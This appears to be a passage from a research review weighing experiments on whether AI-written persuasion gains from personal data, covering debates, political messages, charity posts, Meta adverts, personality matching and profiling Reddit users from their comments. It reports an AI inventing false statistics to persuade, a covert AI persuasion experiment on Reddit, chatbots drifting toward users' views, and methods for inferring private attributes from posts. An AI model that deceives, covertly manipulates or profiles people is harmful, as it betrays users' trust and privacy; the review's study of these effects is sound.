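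In the working paper, the researchers also checked whether the six facts predicted who would change their mind. The odds of moving towards the opponent were 60% higher for Republicans than for Democrats. This was the only significant result among 25 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Even if the difference is real, it could help a persuader choose whom to approach, but not which argument to use.

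### How the format may have affected the results

GPT-4 could write at most six sentences in a whole debate. This limit kept it from making many factual claims, which is largely how later AI systems outperformed expert debaters. The limit may also have made personal data more useful than usual, because picking the right argument for the target matters more when there is room for one than when there is room for ten. An AI chatting without such a limit could therefore be more persuasive than GPT-4 was here and gain less from knowing the target.

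Human debaters who received personal data had to read it and work it into an opening within the same four minutes as everyone else. Many people also had to defend a position they did not hold, though Salvi and colleagues found no sign that this made them less persuasive. These handicaps affect only the comparison between GPT-4 and humans, so they cannot explain a difference between GPT-4 with data and GPT-4 without it.

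GPT-4 could persuade participants without passing for human. In about three-quarters of its debates, participants correctly identified their opponent as an AI when the researchers asked them afterwards.

The advantage of GPT-4 with personal data also seemed to depend on the topic. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, reports that it was weaker, and no longer significant, on highly polarising topics. But the experiment is poor evidence that people resist personalised arguments on the subjects they care about most, because each topic group had only 50 debates per condition and a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

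The groups are also questionable, because Salvi and colleagues found that they matched poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt. Abortion, the death penalty and expanding the Supreme Court were among the topics with weak opinions, while school uniforms and arts education were among those with strong ones. A participant's own first rating predicted whether they would change their answer much better than the topic's group did. People with moderate opinions were more likely to change their answer than people who started out neutral, while people with extreme opinions were no more likely to do so than neutral ones.

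### Later debate experiments

Two later experiments also gave a model personal data before a debate, but both are too small to settle the question. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people each had four debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and read two written arguments. In one debate the model knew the person's age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and personality scores. In another it could invent statistics. A third debate combined the two methods and used three AI agents. One suggested how to appeal to the person, another supplied the false figures and the third wrote the reply.

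The combined strategy had a 51% chance of moving people towards the model's side, compared with 32% for an argument written in advance by a human. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the personal data, because the combined strategy also used false statistics and could reply to people. Timm and colleagues describe the earlier GPT-4 result as an 80% increase in persuasiveness from demographic data, but that figure too compares the model with humans and doesn't measure the gain from personalisation.

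*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the original design. It randomly assigned 266 Americans to read a statement against their own opinion, debate GPT-4o, or debate a version of GPT-4o that had their personal data. The debates lasted at least ten minutes. The personalised model was given far more than six facts: the person's demographics, a one-sentence self-description, measures of openness to change and need for closure, general opinions on related subjects, and a written argument on the debate topic.

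On a five-point scale, people's answers changed by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after a debate with the ordinary chatbot and 0.93 after a debate with the personalised one. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the statement. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 0.06-point gap between the two chatbots has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.4. That range includes both zero and gains larger than the gap between GPT-4 and humans in the earlier debates.

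These figures also count changes in either direction. Someone who was annoyed by the chatbot and came to hold their original view more strongly raises the average as much as someone who moved toward the chatbot's side, so the experiment measures how much people's opinions changed more than how well the chatbot persuaded them.

The chatbots changed their positions more than the people did. Jiang and colleagues asked the model for its opinion after each debate. On average, it had moved 1.19 points without personal data and 1.48 points with it, mostly towards the participant's view. They conclude that personalisation made both sides more changeable, though the difference between the chatbots with and without personal data is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, personal data can also make a model less persuasive, because a model given information about its opponent's views may start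 to agree with them.

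## Political messages, donation appeals and adverts fitted to demographic data

The debate experiments had too few participants to detect a modest personalisation gain. Hackenburg and Margetts tested 8,587 Americans, each of whom read at most one short message. The generic messages were slightly more persuasive than the personalised ones.

### Messages written for one voter

Participants reported their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. The researchers chose them partly because campaigns can find such data in voter databases. GPT-4 then immediately wrote each person a message of about 200 words, arguing for a position on digital privacy, sanctions against China, NATO or renewable energy.

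The researchers randomly assigned 64% of participants to read a message based on one, three, five, seven or nine correct facts about them. Another 16% read a generic message, 10% read a message based on incorrect facts (false personalisation), and 10% read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with reading nothing.

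| Issue | Correct facts | No facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions against China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the personalised messages moved people 1.4 points less than the generic ones. The P value of 0.226 implies a 95% interval from about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so a gain of much more than a point is unlikely. A smaller gain, such as the 0.43 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later measured, is still possible. On China and NATO, the personalised messages did significantly worse. No message changed views much on renewable energy, which nearly everyone already supported.

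Using more facts did not clearly make GPT-4's messages more persuasive. Each additional fact raised the effect by an estimated 0.13 points (interval about −0.07 to +0.33), and messages based on nine facts were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one. The choice of facts also made no significant difference.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three possible explanations. The best arguments on these issues may be the same for almost everyone. GPT-4's assumptions about what particular groups believe may have been wrong. Or those assumptions may have been right about the typical opinion in each group, but messages written for a stereotype may have put off the many Democrats or Catholics who don't fit it.

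The messages based on incorrect facts provide some evidence about these explanations. If GPT-4 had known nothing useful about the groups, correct facts should have worked no better than incorrect ones. On NATO, messages based on correct facts worked 4.7 points better, so GPT-4 was adapting its messages in a way that mattered. Across all four issues, the difference was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. But on NATO, the messages based on correct facts were still less persuasive than the generic ones. One plausible reason is that in 200 words, an argument chosen for a retired nurse in Ohio may displace one that would have persuaded nearly anybody.

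Readers hardly noticed the personalisation. The share who thought their message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves was only 4.3 percentage points higher when the message used correct facts about them than when it was generic.

Teeny and Matz, who study persuasion based on psychological traits, responded that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough and that simple demographic facts could not be expected to help. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the messages showed little sign of personalisation. But they pointed out that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data but usually lack psychological data. They also denied having concluded that personalisation cannot work.

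Their defence of demographic data is only partly convincing, since a person's party can predict their opinion without affecting which argument works best on them. The point about campaigns is stronger. Margetts told the University of Oxford (2024) that the findings went some way towards challenging "grand claims" by leaders of big technology companies about microtargeting with models like GPT, and those claims are about what campaigns could do with the data they have.

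### Microtargeted messages and conversations

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, predicted that a generic message would persuade least, a microtargeted message more, and a six-turn conversation most. They ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one about immigration with 1,862 Americans and one about political topics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial opinion. For the microtargeted messages, it was given much the same data about each person as in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, plus income and marital status. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

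Generic messages, microtargeted messages and ordinary persuasive conversations all moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no significant differences between them. The researchers had expected a "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions and let people find their own reasons to change, to work best. It was often the least effective approach, and it had no significant effect on views about immigration.

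Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. That is precise for a persuasion experiment, but 1.5 points is a large fraction of the effects they measured. If a generic message moves people by 3 points and personalisation makes it a third more persuasive, the difference is only 1 point, and the researchers might well have missed it.

They also cannot show whether personal data helps in a conversation, because GPT-4 had the participant's data in every persuasive conversation. They do show that a conversation with personal data was no more persuasive than a single message without it.

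To see how the texts differed, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and plotted the results so that similar texts lay close together. Generic and microtargeted messages formed separate clusters, so GPT-4 wrote differently when it had personal data. But when they reduced each text to a one-sentence summary of its main argument, the clusters largely overlapped.

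Argyle and colleagues wanted this overlap because it let them compare different ways of presenting similar arguments. It also narrows their conclusion, because GPT-4 mostly repackaged the same argument for different people, and a persuader who chose a different argument for each person might do better. Salvi and colleagues suspected that the opposite happened in their debates, with different issues raised in the same style.

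### Conversations about election candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. The models received each person's preferred candidate, strength of preference, likelihood of voting and most important issue, along with the person's own explanation of why that issue mattered. In Canada and Poland, one conversation moved people's preferences about 5 points on a 100-point scale towards the AI's candidate.

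Two language models then scored how much the AI used each of a list of persuasive strategies in each conversation. Yazan and colleagues reported that personalisation correlated most strongly with persuasion, but this cannot show that personalisation persuaded anyone, because the people in the conversations influence how much the AI personalises.

Suppose that 100 talkative people each shift by 8 points and 100 terse people by 2, whatever the AI does. Talkative people give the AI more information to use, so it personalises 80 of their conversations and only 20 of the terse people's. The average shift is then 6.8 points in the personalised conversations and 3.2 in the rest, even though personalisation had no effect.

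Lin and colleagues left another strategy, answering objections, out of their analysis because of this problem. An AI can answer objections only when people raise them, and those people are probably harder to persuade. The same reasoning applies to personalisation, since people who volunteer details about themselves may be more open to changing their minds.

In Poland, the researchers tested personalisation properly, by randomly assigning some of their 2,118 participants to an AI told not to adapt to the person's views, background, questions or reactions. It was told to acknowledge each reply briefly, then return to arguments for a general audience. These instructions removed much more than advance information, because the AI mostly could not respond to what people typed. It also told fewer stories and made less effort to build rapport.

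Even so, the effect on people's choice of candidate did not differ significantly between the two versions, though the evidence is imprecise. For example, participants who talked to a personalised AI supporting Karol Nawrocki were 13.3 percentage points more likely to choose him in a run-off than those who talked to one supporting his rival, Rafał Trzaskowski. Without personalisation, this gap was an estimated 3.4 points smaller, with an interval from 10.3 points smaller to 3.6 points larger. Personalisation could therefore have contributed nothing or most of the effect.

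Personalisation did seem to matter for turnout among Trzaskowski's supporters. With the personalised AI, those who talked to the version backing him said they were 4.4 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the version backing his opponent. Without personalisation, this effect was 5.2 points smaller (interval 1.0 to 9.4). But the effect was also 3.6 and 6.0 points smaller with two other altered versions of the AI, one of which avoided facts. If the personalised group's result was high by chance, all three alternatives would look worse. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the personalised AI did not significantly raise the stated likelihood of voting.

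### Donations and the cost of a wrong profile

Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. They also gave up nothing by naming a candidate. The experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* involved real money, though very little. The 658 American participants in Study 1 and 642 in Study 2 each read six posts of up to 280 characters, one for each of six cancer charities, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

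GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, a post written for someone of the reader's age group, gender, political side and religiosity, and a falsely personalised post written for someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man would also see posts meant for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman.

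Personalised posts raised significantly more than generic ones only in Study 2. There they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones. The gain was about a quarter of a cent per post.

The researchers attribute the better result in Study 2 to a change of human writers. In Study 1, people with academic training in behavioural science wrote for many different groups, whereas in Study 2 members of the public wrote for people like themselves. This change cannot explain the AI results, because both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts. For these posts alone, the difference between personalised and generic appeals was far from significant in Study 1 (P = 0.77) and just missed significance in Study 2 (P = 0.059). The gain in Study 2 is significant only when human and AI posts are combined. Participants in that study rated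 the AI's generic and personalised posts as equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale.

A charity might gain even less than these donations suggest. All six posts appeared on the same page and competed for the same ten cents, so a personalised post could take money from the others without making anyone more generous.

There is better evidence that false personalisation makes messages less persuasive, at least when an AI writes them. In Study 2, the AI's falsely personalised posts scored 4.55 for persuasiveness, significantly lower than its generic posts, and the pattern was the same in Study 1. Participants did not rate human posts significantly lower when the profile was wrong. Perhaps GPT-4.5 fitted its posts to the profile more obviously than people did, which made a bad fit easier to notice. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages based on incorrect facts were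 half as persuasive as generic ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

The harm matters to any persuader who has to guess, but the experiments differ on how accurate the guesses need to be. Hackenburg and Margetts' estimates favour generic messages even when a campaign's data are perfect. In Study 2, false personalisation raised almost as much money as a generic appeal, so a charity would lose little by guessing wrong. The donation researchers advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when their data are unreliable, which is sensible because the gain from personalisation is so uncertain.

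### Adverts on Meta's platforms

Outside an experiment, people can scroll past a message. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues paid to show AI-written adverts for a newspaper travel article to British users of platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. They ran separate tests for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over.

The researchers compared a picture without text, a picture with generic text, and three kinds of personalised text. The first adapted its tone to the audience, such as by using energetic language for young adults. The second added themes missing from the article, such as nostalgia for older people. The third picked out details from the article that might suit the group. The table shows the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved or otherwise engaged with each ad.

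| Audience | Picture only | Generic text | Adapted tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 or over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from any kind of personalisation, and adapting the tone significantly reduced engagement among older people. A small gain is still possible, since the ads with added themes beat the generic text in all four groups. Combining the published figures gives engagement rates of about 23% for the themed ads and 21% for the generic text. But the study tested three kinds of personalisation, so one of them could easily do this well by chance.

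The platform's algorithm helped decide who saw each advert, as in Matz and colleagues' Facebook campaigns, so El Fraihi and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the text alone. Engagement is also a loose measure of persuasion, since someone can like a travel advert without wanting to travel.

The researchers asked another 800 people from the same groups to choose between the four ads with text. Men, women and young adults most often preferred the generic one, although it had done no better than the others on the platform. Older people thought the ad with the adapted tone would appeal most to their peers, but older users had engaged with it less than with any other text.

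Personalised text had a clearer effect on who saw the ads. In a further test, the researchers let Meta show them to British users of any age and gender. Men made up 63% of the audience for the picture without text, but 54% when the text used a tone meant for women. Details chosen for young adults raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%. But text that adapted its tone or added themes for older people lowered their share from 14% to 8%.

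An advertiser can therefore steer an ad towards some groups through its wording, without selecting them as an audience. So personalised ads could perform better even if they are no more persuasive, because the platform may show them to people who were already likely to respond.

### Demographic data combined with beliefs

Demographic data may be more useful when the AI also knows the person's beliefs about the issue. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. They randomly gave the chatbot each person's demographic data, beliefs about the food's risks, both, or neither. Across all groups, the average attitude towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much the information added to this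 shift, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Information given to the chatbot | Gain over no information, in scale points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic data | 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.23 |
| Beliefs about risk | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.28 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.37 |

Only the combination produced a significant gain, of about 3 points on a 100-point scale (P = 0.031). Xi and colleagues conclude that demographic data and beliefs strengthen persuasion only when a chatbot has both. But the combined gain is close to the sum of the two smaller ones, which would also be expected if each kind of information helped a little and the experiment could detect only the total. It is also possible that neither helped, because the combined gain would not be significant under a common correction for three comparisons, which requires a P value below 0.017.

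The researchers also report that the combination worked mainly on people who already saw little risk in genetically modified food. It raised the shift by a statistically significant 0.26 points among these 257 people, and by a non-significant 0.16 points among the 556 who saw more risk. The difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, so the experiment provides little evidence that worried people respond differently to personalisation.

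Nearly all participants (94%) had some college education, so the result may not hold for the Chinese public as a whole. The comparison may also understate how much knowing the target helps, because participants in every group told the chatbot what concerned them about genetically modified food before it said anything. Even the generic chatbot could therefore address that concern in its first reply.

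## Messages matched to personality and moral values

Two voters of the same age and party can support a climate law for different reasons, one because poor districts suffer most from heat and the other because the law protects the place they grew up in. Teeny and Matz argue that demographic experiments find so little effect because age and party are only weak clues to why a reason appeals to someone, while personality and values affect this directly. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny gives the example of a science-fiction fan who receives an advert for a fantasy film. The genres seem similar, but the fan may dislike dragons and elves, which a more precise profile would show.

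Researchers have mostly tested the idea with the Big Five personality traits and with five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

### Adverts and speeches written by ChatGPT

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. They prompted GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT with about a sentence, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The table shows whether people responded significantly better to messages matched to them.

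| Study | People | Message and trait | Compared with | Rated persuasiveness | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone ads, four personality traits | Ad for the opposite trait | Better for three traits | Not measured |
| 1b | 471 | Same ads | Ad for the opposite trait | Better for three traits | Not measured |
| 2 | 192 | Trainer ads, four personality traits | Ad for the opposite trait | Better for two traits | Not measured |
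| 2 | 192 | Exercise messages, hope of gain or fear of loss | Message for the opposite focus | No clear effect | Not measured |
| 2 | 192 | Climate speeches, five moral foundations | Speeches for the other foundations | Better for three foundations | Not measured |
| 3a | 192 | iPhone ads, openness and extraversion | Ads for other traits | Better for both | Higher for extraversion |
| 3b | 196 | Climate speeches, political ideology | Speeches for the other side's values | Better | Higher |
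| 3c | 320 | iPhone ads and climate speeches | Mismatched message | Better for both | No clear effect |
| 4 | 297 | Ads for a trip to Rome and for trainers | Generic ad | Better for Rome only | Higher for Rome only |

Only Study 4 used a generic message. In the first two studies, people mostly saw two ads side by side and marked on an 11-point scale which was more effective. More extraverted people leaned further towards the extravert ad, but this doesn't show that either ad would be more effective than a generic one. The difference could also come from the harm of a mismatch, which Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found to be larger than the benefit of a match for appeals concerning political values.

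In Study 3c, Matz, Teeny and colleagues made the test harder by showing each person only one version of a message. Matched messages still got better ratings, but they did not clearly increase how much people would pay for the phone or donate to the politician, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. In the two earlier studies that asked about money, people one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for an iPhone advertised to extraverts, and people one standard deviation more liberal said they would give $2 more to a politician who appealed to liberal values. The payments and donations were hypothetical in all three studies.

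For Study 4, the researchers invited back people whose personality scores they had collected six to nine months earlier. For each product, ChatGPT wrote each person an ad tailored to the trait on which they were furthest from average. Everyone rated this ad and one of five generic ads. For the trip to Rome, people rated the personalised ad 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would spend $58 more, with an interval of about $23 to $94. For trainers, neither difference was significant.

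This is the best evidence in the paper that matching adds something to a generic message, but Study 4 didn't show anyone an ad written for a different personality, so we can't tell how much the fit mattered. The personalised ads may have been better for everyone. In the published examples, all three personalised Rome ads are longer than the generic one, and the ad for people low in conscientiousness has about 120 words, compared with 70 in the generic ad.

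An advertiser would also have less accurate information about personality. The old and new personality scores in Study 4 correlated at 0.88, whereas Perla and colleagues put the correlation between personality and predictions of it from online traces at about 0.22. If the whole $58 came from matching the message to personality, and the gain shrank in proportion to the profile's accuracy, about $15 would remain.

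### When everyone prefers the same version

People can differ in how strongly they prefer an ad and still agree on which one is best. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) measured both in three experiments with 618 people in China, most of them young graduates. GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages for people high or low in a trait, and participants compared them.

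In the first experiment, matching worked for only one of four combinations of topic and trait. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 had changed the substance of its messages as well as their style. Its smartwatch message for conventional people listed quick access to health data, calls and payments, while the one for open-minded people described the watch as "a creative extension of your individuality". In the second experiment, the researchers specified which features GPT-4 should mention in both versions. People then preferred the version that matched them in nearly all comparisons, with differences of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations between the high and low groups. The third experiment extended this to five more topics. Keeping the features the same seems to help, but the researchers tested the two kinds of prompt on separate samples rather than randomly assigning people to them.

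But many messages appealed to everyone. For a music festival, the average participant preferred the extravert version by at least 0.65 standard deviations. The largest matching effect anywhere in that experiment was 0.68 standard deviations, so if introverts and extraverts were groups of similar size, each differed from the average by at most about 0.34. Introverts must therefore have preferred the extravert version too, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more, and knowing people's personalities would not change which ad a promoter should send them.

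For bottled water, there was no such favourite, so matching might have improved the choice of message. But Xu and colleagues included no generic messages, and a plain description of the water could have done as well as either version.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) covers personality matching and general persuasion techniques in separate studies. In the first, 400 Americans saw a one-line phone ad aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism, written by either GPT-3.5 or a human. Open people who saw GPT-3.5's openness ad rated their interest in buying at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 among less open people who saw the same ad. Highly neurotic people who saw the neuroticism ad were slightly less interested than others who saw it, but the difference was not significant.

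The first result comes from comparing different people reading the same ad, so it may not show the benefit of personalisation that the researchers describe. Open people may be keener on new phones whatever the ad says. When participants later chose among all four ads, they picked one of the two openness ads 58% of the time, so these may have been better ads for a phone.

The second study used no personal information and built ads around four general techniques: appeals to authority, popularity, rational argument and scarcity. Of 800 participants, 59.1% preferred the AI's ad to a human-made one, whereas AI and human ads had been about equally popular in the personality study. This difference doesn't show that general techniques work better than matching, because both studies compared AI with human authors. The second study also used newer models and added images, and Meguellati and colleagues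 warn that the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.

### Political adverts and the 2,490 extra people

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political ads on people in the UK. They first used a language model to score how well the text of each of ten real Facebook ads would suit people high in openness. Participants rated how persuasive the ads were on a five-point scale and completed a questionnaire measuring their own openness. The researchers then calculated how far each person's score was from each ad's score, in standard deviations.

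The researchers repeated the procedure with AI-written ads. GPT-3 and ChatGPT each rewrote real ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The researchers then picked the ten pairs from each model that differed most.

| Ads | People | Change in rating per standard deviation of mismatch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook ads, first study | 440 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
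| Real Facebook ads, second study | about 800 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

The AI's ads had much smaller effects than the real ones, probably in part because the real ads promoted different causes. People high in openness tend to be more liberal, so an ad matched to their personality may have been one they agreed with. The two AI versions of an ad argued for the same thing, which makes them a fairer test of matching.

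The ChatGPT result may also be less certain than it looks. Simchon and colleagues report about 48,000 degrees of freedom, which implies that their model treated each person's six answers about each ad as separate observations. If those answers were almost identical, the model would have counted one judgement six times. In the extreme case, correcting for this would lower the test statistic for ChatGPT's ads from 4.25 to about 1.7, too low for significance. The results for the real ads would still be significant.

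Simchon and colleagues describe the effects as small but argue that they could matter in an election. In a simulation, they counted someone as persuaded if their rating exceeded 3, the middle of the scale. Replacing an ad that had a typical mismatch with a perfectly matched one persuaded 2,490 more people per 100,000. Replacing the worst-matched ad with the best-matched one persuaded 11,405 more per 100,000.

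A rough calculation for the real ads gives a number similar to the published estimate. Suppose ratings, people's scores and ads' scores all follow bell curves, and ratings have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The typical mismatch is then about 0.95 standard deviations. Removing it raises the average rating of the real ads by 0.07 × 0.95, or about 0.067 points. The share of ratings above 3 rises from 50% to 52.7%, or about 2,700 more people in 100,000. For ChatGPT's ads, the average rating rises by 0.029 points, which adds only about 1,100 people. The published estimate therefore seems to describe the human-written ads.

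In both cases, the people who count as newly persuaded are those whose rating rose from just below 3 to just above it. Someone who moves from 2.98 to 3.01 has hardly changed their opinion of the ad and may not have changed their vote. If the cutoff were 4 instead of 3, the calculation would give about 1,700 people for the real ads and 700 for ChatGPT's. None of these figures measures a gain over a generic ad, because the baseline is an ad that fits the person imperfectly.

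Warnings may not remove whatever advantage matching has. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched political ads in three studies, and the matched ads kept their advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). In Study 1b of the ChatGPT experiments, telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities also did not significantly weaken the preference for matching ads.

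### Rating a message as persuasive and being persuaded

Most of these studies asked people to rate how persuasive messages were and didn't measure whether their opinions changed. The two results can differ because people tend to find arguments for views they already hold convincing. A vegetarian may rate a leaflet against eating meat as very persuasive even though it hasn't changed what they believe or eat.

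In *Bytes of a Feather*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The model argued for or against a proposal and behaved like an introvert or an extravert. People rated it as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, with correlations of about 0.25, but their opinions moved further towards the model's side when it disagreed with them.

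Part of the second finding is unsurprising, because someone who already agrees with the model has little room to move towards it, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Eder and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation, so they could not subtract this drift. Their results still show that a rating of persuasiveness partly measures agreement. Similarity between the model's personality and the participant's made no significant difference to either measure. This is weak evidence about matching, because the researchers changed how the AI behaved without fitting its arguments to the person.

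Matz, Teeny and colleagues knew that people asked about an ad may answer a different question, such as whether they like iPhones. Their side-by-side comparisons reduce this problem because both ads are for the same phone. But the comparisons measure which ad people think is better, and someone can clearly prefer one ad even if neither persuades them.

Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated with attitudes or intentions at r = 0.41, so ratings account for about 17% of the variation in those outcomes. If higher ratings changed attitudes at this rate, which is a generous assumption, removing the typical mismatch from ChatGPT's ads would move attitudes by 0.012 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is about 0.3 points, close to the 0.43-point gain from personalisation that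 Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured directly. The effects in the personality-matching studies and the large political experiments may therefore differ less in size than in how researchers describe them.

Other outcomes don't always change together either. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charitable giving changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. Hackenburg and Margetts likewise pointed out in their reply to Teeny and Matz that they had measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

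### When matching might work

In the title of their 2024 letter, Teeny and Matz call for understanding "when", not "if", AI can improve personalised persuasion. In the ChatGPT studies, matching worked most reliably for openness and extraversion, and never for agreeableness. The researchers suggest that a language model may have seen more text about the first two traits in training because they are easier to observe. They also suggest that a trip offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes, and that matching matters more for expensive purchases because people care more about choosing well. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing which results were significant, and nobody has yet tested them by varying only the price or the type of product.

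*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) proposes classifying studies by the source and type of personal information, how complex the personalisation is and how the message reaches people. According to a Kellogg Insight article, studies commonly find that individualised messages work better than generic ones, which is hard to reconcile with the large political experiments. But the article also reports that AI is currently more useful for choosing who sees an ad than for personalising its text, and that too much personalisation may put people off.

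The effect of personality matching may also depend on repeated exposure. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), ninety people rated AI-written messages encouraging physical activity. Their ratings were more strongly associated with how many personality-matched messages they saw than with whether any particular message was matched. Single-message experiments could therefore miss a benefit that builds up over time, though ninety people's ratings are weak evidence that it exists.

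A more detailed profile might also help, but only if the model can use it. Matz, Teeny and colleagues originally planned to give ChatGPT each person's whole personality profile. In trials, it wrote one sentence for openness, another for extraversion and a third for conscientiousness, instead of working out what would appeal to someone who was both curious and shy. They went back to using one trait at a time. Current models could probably combine the traits better, but a more coherent message is not necessarily more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured attitudes directly, models told to use moral reframing (fitting an argument to the target's moral values) were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

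## Profiles inferred from posting history: the Reddit experiment

In most of the experiments described so far, participants reported their own age, party or personality in a questionnaire. An AI trying to persuade people online will rarely have such answers, but a language model can guess them from the years of comments that many people have posted. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used such guesses in a secret experiment on a Reddit forum. By the forum's own scoring, AI-written comments changed people's views far more often than human comments did, but the AI comments that used guesses about the reader did barely better than the ones that didn't.

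### Guessing who wrote a post

To profile someone, a researcher pastes their comments into a prompt and asks a model about the author. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert investigator in a guessing game. The model reasons through the comments' content and style, then gives its three best guesses about an attribute such as age. The instructions in *GraphProfiler* (2026) list useful clues to age, including school and career dates, the ages of a person's children and mentions of retirement. In an invented example, someone complains about finding a secondary school for their eldest child and recalls a concert from their first year at university. A reader could guess that they are in their forties even though they haven't stated their age.

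In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) presented the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal details from text. They gave several models comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked them to guess each user's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time.

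The figure for an average Reddit user is probably lower, because human readers labelled the profiles by hand and could only label people who had left enough clues. A "right" answer is therefore one that agrees with a careful reader. Outsiders cannot easily check the result, because the researchers kept the profiles private to protect the people in them. *SPARC* (2026) describes two alternative datasets. One labels more than 300,000 Reddit users by what they have openly said about themselves, which also favours people who reveal a lot. The other consists of comments that AI systems wrote while playing invented people.

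Accuracy also depends on the attribute. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), a study of Reddit comments, gender and age were easier to predict than personality, and some forums revealed much more than others. Political orientation, which a political campaign would particularly want to know, can be difficult to infer. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), it was the attribute that models judged least accurately among survey respondents. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) used the adverts people had seen instead of their posts. Google's Gemini identified gender correctly 76% of the time, but preferred party only 42% and age group 41%. Always guessing the most common age group would have been right 21% of the time. Newer models can probably find more clues, but their accuracy is still limited by how much the data reveals.

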